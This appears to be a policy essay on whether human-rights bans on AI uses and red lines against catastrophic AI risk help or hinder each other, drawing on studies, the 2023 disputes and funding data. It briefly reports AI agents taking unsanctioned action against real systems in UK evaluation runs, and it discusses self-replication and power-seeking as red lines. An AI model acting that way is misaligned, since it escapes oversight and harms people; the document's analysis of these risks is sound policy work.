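# Human-rights bans on AI uses and red lines against catastrophic AI risk: whether the two agendas help or hinder each other

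## Two kinds of AI ban and how each could help or hinder the other

Campaigners, scientists and governments have proposed two kinds of ban on artificial intelligence. A use ban prohibits people or organisations from using an AI system for certain purposes. Examples include bans on mass surveillance in public places and on social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct and treats them accordingly. A frontier red line prohibits building or releasing advanced AI with a specified dangerous capability or behaviour, such as the ability to copy itself without human approval or to give real help with biological weapons. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

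Calls for use bans come mainly from rights groups, which approach AI through human rights, discrimination, privacy and accountability. EDRi's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* (2021), an open letter from European Digital Rights and 61 other organisations, urged the European Commission to include prohibitions in its coming AI law. The uses they wanted banned included biometric mass surveillance, AI at borders, social scoring and predictive policing, according to EPIC's *Civil Society Groups Urge EU to Prohibit Certain Red-Line Uses of AI* (2021), a notice from an American privacy organisation that signed the letter. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) gives the usual justification that some harms are inherent in a system's purpose, so no safeguard is enough, and that international human rights law already requires states to restrict them.

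Frontier red lines come mainly from safety groups, which focus on the risk of catastrophe, including loss of human control. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take actions that unduly increase its own power, or help substantially with weapons of mass destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group, goes much further. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on AI that far exceeds human ability.

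Both camps use the phrase "red lines", so the phrase alone is not enough to tell which kind of ban a speaker means. The severity of the harm does not distinguish the two kinds either. A rule against letting an AI system make nuclear launch decisions is a use ban, even though breaking it could kill millions.

The division between the camps began among researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace safety research to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence and extinction, and to the effective altruism movement, which made reducing such risks a moral priority. Ethics research, the academic field closest to the rights groups, drew on critical theory and the social study of science, and focused on bias and accountability in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller examined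 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same camp.

### Enforcement before and after release

The same face-recognition program can find a lost child or identify everyone who attended a protest. Examining the program before its sale cannot reveal which of these the buyer intends, so an enforcer usually learns of a forbidden use only afterwards, from a complaint, a leak or an audit. A capability, by contrast, is a property of the model, so testers can look for it before release. They can give the model a series of weapons problems, or place it on an isolated network and watch whether it copies itself to another machine. If it succeeds, the developer can withhold it.

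Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, rely on the same distinction. They examined rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, and counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on harmful outcomes. About half of the use prohibitions were binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, and none of the 127 defined a capability threshold at which it would take effect. The count excludes defence and national security, as well as the United States and China, whose developers build most of the leading models.

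So legislators have mostly chosen bans that can be enforced only after the fact. But testing in advance is still an unsolved problem. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site in support of international red lines, says that self-replication is fairly easy to define because it consists of identifiable actions, but concedes that "power-seeking" is hard to distinguish from the ordinary use of resources for a harmless goal. It also concedes that developers of systems built on large language models probably cannot prove that those systems will stay within a given line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would nonetheless place that burden of proof on developers. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed over whether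 red lines on automated research would work, and one at a frontier laboratory called verifying compliance "a nightmare".

Tests before release also come too late to enforce a ban on building a model, because the model must already exist to be tested. Scher and colleagues therefore use total computation as a proxy and would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Testing also carries risks. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

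Use bans can also be partly enforced in advance. The essay on the OECD site describes a hypothetical rule that AI systems must be unable, by design, to conduct public surveillance, even when a user asks. A regulator could test for that before release. But most existing use bans bind the deployer, and the office that investigates complaints against a police force has little of the equipment or staff needed to test a frontier model.

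### Five ways the agendas could affect each other

The precedent argument is that enacted use bans make later frontier red lines easier to adopt. A legislature that has already declared some AI unacceptable has a legal category, a scale of penalties and perhaps a regulator that it can extend. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, follows this reasoning when it lists the EU AI Act's prohibited practices (Article 5) among the precedents to build on. Evidence for the argument would be a frontier limit whose drafters borrowed wording or institutions from a use ban, or a pattern of jurisdictions with use bans adopting frontier limits sooner than similar jurisdictions without them. The argument would be weaker if frontier limits were just as common where no use ban exists, or if lawmakers cited use bans as proof that they had already dealt with AI.

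The figures from Schwab and colleagues are early evidence against use bans serving as a precedent for capability bans. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan have more than half of the use prohibitions, while the capability prohibitions are concentrated in the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India, mostly in advisory language. Prohibitions of every kind were most common where criminal law or online-safety regulation could already be used to impose them. But the EU adopted its bans only in 2024, so legislatures have had little time to build on them. Precedent could also run in the other direction if an institute that tests models for weapons knowledge later began testing for manipulation or surveillance.

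A second possibility is that the two agendas share a coalition. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt because they fear losing control of AI, but they point out that it would also reduce other dangers and that people with no fear of misaligned AI may support it anyway. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes discussions at the Athens Roundtable, a policy meeting where participants listed human rights and justice as red-line domains alongside loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, although the organisers did not present the specific proposals as a full consensus. Joint lists and signatures take little effort, so better evidence of a coalition would be a rights group spending staff time on a frontier AI bill, or a safety group continuing to campaign on police cameras after securing the clause it wanted. Organisations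 that sign and then do nothing, or that refuse to join because of who else is involved, would be evidence against it. Roytburg and Miller give some reason to expect such a coalition to be fragile, at least among researchers, since they found that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps.

The most familiar complaint is the distraction argument, which holds that attention to one set of AI risks reduces attention to the other. Rights groups have mostly directed it at warnings of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised concern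 about catastrophe and did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, they lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms are by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect did not recur in the larger experiment that followed.

Those experiments are fairly good evidence about readers but weak evidence about parliaments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also notes that they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Better evidence would come from a setting where time is limited, such as a committee's hearing schedule or a summit agenda. The argument would be stronger if time for one set of risks fell as time for the other rose, and weaker if both rose together. Even a fall in one alongside a rise in the other could have another cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI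 Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the argument into separate causal steps and finds a simpler explanation for one of them, namely that ChatGPT drew interest and investment into AI and the talk of extinction followed.

Competition for money and bargaining power can hurt one agenda without changing anyone's opinions. A foundation may move a grant from a privacy programme to a safety programme. A legislator may give up a ban on face recognition to save a rule on frontier models, or the reverse. Grant records would support the competition claim if funding for one agenda fell when the same donors took up the other. Successive drafts of a law would support it if sponsors visibly traded one ban for the other. It would count against the claim if the new money came from donors who would never have funded the older cause, or if the abandoned ban had too few votes to pass anyway.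 That last condition is hard to check, because negotiators would naturally trade away a ban that lacked the votes.

Bundling means putting use bans and frontier red lines into one campaign, law or treaty, so that supporters must accept both. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) showed that adding an issue to a negotiation can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. It is evidence that bundling helps if a government signs the package after refusing the frontier red lines alone, and evidence that it hinders if a government refuses the package but would have signed the frontier red lines alone. Governments are usually offered only one of the two, so the evidence has to come from earlier drafts, votes on single articles and negotiators' accounts.

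### A package offered to three states

Suppose three states are considering frontier limits and a surveillance ban. Each government scores a measure by how much better or worse it is for that government than no agreement, which scores zero. It joins anything it scores above zero. Because the scores reflect the government's own interests, a government may give −2 to a surveillance ban that its residents would welcome.

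| State | Frontier limits | Surveillance ban | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | +1, accepts |
| B | +1 | −2 | −1, refuses |
| C | −1 | +2 | +1, accepts |

If the measures are separate, A and B join the frontier limits, while C, the only one that wants the surveillance ban, stays out. If the measures are packaged together, A and C join and B refuses, so the frontier limits still have two members, but with C in place of B.

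The frontier limits may depend on particular states, such as those that host the leading developers or make the chips. If the limits need both A and B, the separate offer works and the bundled one fails. If they need both A and C, the reverse is true. If they need only A, they do equally well under both offers, and bundling also brings A into a surveillance ban that it would never have accepted alone. If they need all three states, both offers fail.

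*Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) distinguishes linkage, in which states may trade concessions across issues, from tie-in, a rule that every agreement must cover all the issues. Dropping the tie-in resolves the last case, because A and C can then sign both measures while B signs only the frontier limits, and each of the three ends at +1. A would prefer the frontier limits alone (+3), but they achieve nothing without C, so A has a reason to accept the other measure in exchange for C's participation.

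The fixed scores also ignore how one country's refusal can change what the package is worth to another. A may value frontier limits at +3 only because it expects B to obey them too. If B's refusal cuts that value to +1, the package is worth −1 to A, so A leaves as well and C is alone. In Conconi and Perroni's model of trade and cross-border pollution, each country's gains depend on what the others do. They found that a tie-in can have no effect, help, or make an otherwise stable agreement unstable. It tended to help when the environmental stakes were small relative to the trade stakes and outsiders could free-ride on a partial environmental deal. It could do harm when compliance was expensive and free-riding was limited, because a single country might then do better outside every agreement.

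Such packages sometimes succeed. Conconi (2018) recounts in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* that governments in the Uruguay Round of trade talks had to accept most of the agreements as a whole, including rules on intellectual property that went well beyond tariffs. She adds that each additional issue or party makes bargaining slower and more difficult, which may explain why such linkage is more common in regional agreements than in global ones.

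Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to frontier development needs both the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up. A surveillance ban depends much less on other countries joining, since a country that adopts one protects its residents from its own police whatever its neighbours do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* organisers cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as proof that middle powers and civil society can produce binding law when the largest military powers refuse to join. That example suits use bans better than frontier limits, and combining the two in a package that takes effect only when the United States and China have both signed would delay the surveillance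 ban unnecessarily.

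## The 2023 dispute over whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The distraction argument became a public quarrel in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

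Some of the researchers cited in the letter objected to it. Its first footnote listed twelve works as evidence that AI could pose profound risks, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth researcher asked whether language models could be too big. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March, Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring harms already under way "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and her co-authors also issued a joint reply. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues summarise it in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) as a call to concentrate on concrete short-term risks instead.

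Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, shared its concern about catastrophe but thought its signatories had misidentified the cause. She and Bucknall had argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse through their social and political effects. She told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to do this.

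The Future of Life Institute replied the same day. Its staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power were "deeply concerning", and that these and the dangers of advanced AI were not mutually exclusive. They pointed to their support for the EU AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing researchers implied only that they supported the sentence that cited them, not the whole letter.

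### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention present harms, but in the press release the group's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments should confront the threat to human existence while they dealt with misuse and misinformation.

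The executives' signatures strengthened the critics' case, because the people warning of extinction were also building the technology and asking to help write its rules. In June the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, arguing that such talk encouraged countries to race and allowed a small group of technologists to dominate the debate over regulation. Hanna and Bender (2023), writing in *Scientific American*, complained that too much AI research came from companies or from academics with disproportionate industry funding, and that much of it could not be reproduced. Their examples were a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and OpenAI's technical reports on the model. The pause letter had cited the Microsoft paper and OpenAI's technical report as its evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.

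However, companies' interests differed. No leader of Meta signed the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction argument. A company that wants to avoid limits on frontier models has as much reason to dismiss the risk of extinction as another has to talk about it, so we can infer little from a speaker's employer about which agenda benefits.

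The dispute reached government in the autumn, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter calling it a missed opportunity. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, names the coordinators as Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control over data and AI, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Privacy International and trade union federations from several continents also signed. The signatories objected to a closed event "overly focused on speculation" about frontier systems, where the companies building those systems would help set the rules. They wanted attention for people fired by an algorithm, profiled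 by postcode when applying for a loan, or subjected to biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

The signatories also said that dealing with these harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is an early version of the precedent argument, made by the rights groups. They asked governments to start with present harms, which is compatible with later limits on frontier AI.

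In a blunter statement from Amnesty International, Damini Satija, who led its work on algorithmic accountability, said that speculation about existential threats was coming at the expense of people whose rights AI was already affecting. The British government held that existing international bodies and domestic policy were better suited than the summit to deal with bias and misinformation. But Satija pointed out that a week earlier Sunak had promoted AI as a way to catch benefit fraud, without acknowledging research on discrimination by such systems. If domestic policy was also failing to deal with this harm, leaving it off the summit agenda mattered more.

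Some critics rejected the choice between present harms and future risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South, where online misinformation campaigns predate large language models, as in Kenya. On this view, both camps were debating priorities set in rich countries.

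### The objection to expected-value reasoning

Two years later AlgorithmWatch, a rights group that investigates automated decisions, gave the distraction argument a philosophical basis. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are real and that work on present and future harms could in principle complement each other. But they criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions, and especially its use of expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability.

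Suppose a safety project lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, it saves 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people now alive, or about ten million people if ten trillion future people also count. Even if the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, the larger figure is still 10,000. A campaign against a discriminatory welfare system is unlikely to rank as high by this measure, however serious the violations it would end. Loi and colleagues therefore argue that the two approaches remain at odds "because one framework is designed to override the other".

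They add that the probabilities come from asking experts about something that has never happened, so they can't be checked by repeated trials, as the odds of a coin toss can. If rights are constraints on how people may be treated, larger benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh a violation. Dignity is hard to express as a number, so the calculation leaves it out, even though nobody has shown that it matters less.

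Loi and colleagues also challenge longtermists with an argument about existential risk. They argue that human rights violations may erode democracy, which may make societies worse at coordinating, which may leave them unable to deal with existential threats. They call this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and say that longtermists neglect it because shorter causal chains are easier to model, though they acknowledge that confirming such a bias would take empirical research. Each uncertain step also makes a chain less probable, but the case for misalignment has several steps too.

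Their account of corporate motives is less persuasive. They say longtermist ethics focuses on risks that do not threaten current business models. That may be true of a company that funds research on controlling future systems while still selling its current ones. But a six-month halt to training larger models would have interrupted the core business of every frontier developer, and a permanent frontier red line would hurt that business more.

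### Replies from the safety side

The case for frontier limits can be made by counting only people alive today. An often-cited survey of machine-learning researchers found a median estimate of 5% for an outcome as bad as human extinction from human-level AI. For a population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. Counting future generations decides the comparison with present harms only when the probability is tiny. At 5%, people mostly disagree about whether the estimate deserves any trust.

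The critics have support from philosophy on that question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines recent versions of the argument that advanced AI would tend to seek power and finds them inadequate. That argument is one of the two main arguments for existential risk, and the paper concludes that the present level of political concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. This is a better objection than distraction because it would count against frontier red lines even if they took no time or money from anything else.

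Treating rights as constraints also separates the two agendas less than Loi and colleagues suggest. A government can ban both social scoring and the release of models that help build biological weapons, and obeying one ban does not require breaking the other. The bans conflict only when there isn't enough money or bargaining power for both. Loi and colleagues also argue that rights violations can lead to collapse, which gives longtermists a reason to support bans on AI uses. Some safety researchers already reason this way about surveillance and the lock-in of authoritarian rule.

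The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He agreed that regulation must address both kinds of risk and recommended that the same institutions consider them together, since separate specialists might work inefficiently.

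Torben Swoboda and colleagues, including Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, give the most systematic reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the distraction argument as a claim that talk of extinction has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, corporate control over how the public discusses risk, and legislation aimed at future systems. For the argument to hold, each effect must exist, result from talk of extinction, and take attention away from present harms. They find weaknesses throughout. For example, executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and industries such as tobacco usually played down their dangers.

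Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. These examples show that policymakers could still act on present harms after the warnings of 2023, but not how much more they might have done without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about current systems may prioritize removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless.

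### Experiments on readers

The best-known test of the distraction argument is a set of three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published in *PNAS* in April 2025. They ran the first on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once. The groups that read about catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits each saw five headlines with short introductions. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite these from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

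Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the estimated effect of the catastrophe headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
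|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
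| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, although only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one negative estimate, from the second study, narrowly misses the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study found nothing similar, but it did not repeat the second exactly. Its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. They were also all American, while half of those in the second study were British, so an effect confined to British readers could have disappeared.

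The distraction argument also depends on attention being limited. A legislator who spends an hour on one kind of harm cannot spend it on the other, but the ratings don't capture this constraint because a participant can give both nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read headlines about immediate harms, but their main analysis does not test the reverse effect, whether those headlines reduced concern about catastrophe.

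In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the policy version of the argument had also failed, because the safety and ethics camps had benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to cooperate.

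Independent replications are hard to find, and the 2026 surveys cover related but different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a book talk on 11 March 2026. It reports only measures related to existential risk, so it cannot show whether concern about anything else fell. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three areas of AI risk that worried them most over the five years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). These leading concerns come from both agendas.

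### Searches and campaign messages

Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google searches as a sign that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while warnings of extinction spread. Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures normally vary) higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation, while those for autonomous weapons fell by the same amount. Prominent critics of present harms also seem to have gained Twitter followers faster than before.

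These figures show that interest in present harms did not collapse, but they show little else, because ChatGPT was making people curious about every aspect of AI. A statistical model designed to remove this general interest showed mostly small effects. More searches about extinction were associated with slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. These results depend on the assumption that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe because a single news story that year could mention both.

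Extinction may also have attracted too little public attention to distract much from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

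Trippenbach and colleagues work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want stronger policy against AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and tested which messages would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans fifteen sets of four messages, drawn from eighteen messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last.

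Unlike the rating scales, this method forces a choice, but it measures persuasiveness, not distraction. Nobody checked whether participants later signed a petition or contacted a representative. The results also don't favour the rights groups' agenda over the safety groups'. None of the six themes was surveillance or discrimination, and inequality, the closest theme, did poorly. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

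Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build public demand for measures against AI risks more broadly. If safety groups follow that advice, people whose main fear is extinction would help publicize present harms. Rights groups might reasonably ask whether those people would keep campaigning on present harms after winning limits on frontier AI.

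### Newspaper space and political time

Counting what newspapers print tests the original complaint more directly than asking readers how they feel. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using a language model, they extracted 47,731 negative impacts of AI from 16,312 articles and sorted them into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones.

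So existential risk did not dominate the news over the full period. But it could have done so for a few weeks without this showing in a total for almost three years, and the weeks before a summit or a vote may matter most. The sample is also incomplete because paywalls and missing pages left Allaham and colleagues with the text of only about a quarter of the articles they tried to retrieve.

Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were substantively about AI. Three readers classified each as stressing short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. The emphasis on short-term risks grew from 2022 onwards, contrary to what a simple distraction argument implies. Academics wrote 31 of the articles and politicians 14, so the study is better evidence of which experts reached the newspapers than of what occupied parliament.

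The Bletchley summit's agenda is the most direct evidence from 2023 of how politicians divided their time between the two sets of concerns. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Rights groups could fairly call that an unequal division. But Sunak had called the summit because of frontier AI, and without the extinction warnings there might have been no summit, and so no roundtable on rights. Swoboda and colleagues defend the emphasis by comparing it with that of climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. The comparison works only if someone is dealing with AI's present harms at home, which Satija disputed.

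*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a further argument, from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A survey of newspaper readers would not detect this effect if it occurred among the officials who decide what to investigate. Politicians can also use the distraction argument against the safety agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee listed cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as the near-term risks, omitting most of the harms in the Bletchley letter, including biometric surveillance and dismissal by algorithm.

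## Grants, fellowships and access to lawmakers

Rights groups also say the safety field has an unfair funding advantage. Loi and colleagues complain that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources", and point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the field's largest donor, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The $336 million looks like an old running total, because *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) had put Open Philanthropy's spending on harms from future AI at more than $330 million two years earlier. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million.

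An advantage of that size does not by itself show that rights groups lost money or access.

### What the two fields spend

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the second half of 2026, gives totals for technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and helping new organisations start). It doesn't list policy, so Coefficient's full spending on AI is probably higher. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, covers eleven funders. Many of its figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it through another.

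On the rights side, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025. The members include Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Their $500 million combines a shared fund with grants members make on their own, and covers democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The announcement does not give each member's share. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first payments from the shared fund, and the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists some of MacArthur's own grants.

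European foundations pool money for similar work through the European AI & Society Fund. The fund counts 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries in its *Annual report 2025*, and the grants directory Granted AI lists the amounts. The fund announced a newer pledge in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

| Funder | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
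| | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| | 2026, forecast | over $1 billion | The same |
| Eleven safety funders, including Coefficient | 2025 | about $550 million | AI safety grants, sum of estimates |
| | 2026, forecast | about $1.8 billion | The same |
| Humanity AI | five years from late 2025 | $500 million | All ten members' grants in the five areas |
| Humanity AI shared fund | May 2026 | $8 million | First grants, to 12 organisations |
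| MacArthur | after October 2025 | $10 million | Its own grants in support of Humanity AI |
| European AI & Society Fund | 2025 | €4 million | Public-interest groups in Europe |
| | since 2020 | €13.6 million | The same |

Humanity AI averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026, and some of it will go to schools and the arts. The gap in campaigning power is probably smaller than the gap in grants. Amnesty International and the trade unions, which signed the open letter about the Bletchley summit, are funded largely by their members, and none of these totals includes that money. Much of the safety money also pays for research rather than lobbying for red lines. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for alignment research, and Coefficient encourages other grantees to budget more for computing. Comparing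 the two fields' policy budgets would be fairer, but the published totals don't separate policy from other spending.

### Whether one field's money came from the other

Loi and colleagues do not name a foundation that cut a grant to a rights group to pay for safety work, and no clear example has come to light. The two agendas also have mostly different donors. None of the eleven funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* belongs to Humanity AI. Ford, MacArthur and Mellon have long given to justice, education or the arts, and seem very unlikely to have otherwise funded alignment research. If AI safety has displaced anything at Coefficient, it is most likely other programmes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, but Coefficient says it is increasing its giving to both.

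Safety donors also say they have more money than they can spend well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to give tens of billions of dollars, with too few advisers to find and vet projects. It predicts that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have reason to make a job sound important, but Coefficient's update also names staff time as the organization's main constraint. If people are scarcer than money, the two fields may compete for staff. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to pay more to attract talent, and policy analysts who could work in either field may choose the higher salary, though nobody seems to have counted how many do.

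There is little evidence that safety money prompted the new rights money, and the AI boom explains both increases more simply. Rights funders had certainly noticed the safety donors, since Loi and colleagues cite the European fund for tracking the spread of effective altruist money and staff into politics and philanthropy. But that fund was making grants in 2020, well before the quarrel over the pause letter, and the founders of Humanity AI presented it as an answer to the power of AI companies. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them", and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) described the aim similarly. MacArthur's announcement mentions neither safety donors nor extinction.

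Campaigners for use bans may face stiffer competition from other causes their own donors support. The first grants from Humanity AI's shared fund included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. But when Humanity AI (2026) opened a further $10 million to applicants in September, it limited the call to education, labour and the arts, leaving out democracy and security, the two areas where a campaign against face recognition would fit most easily.

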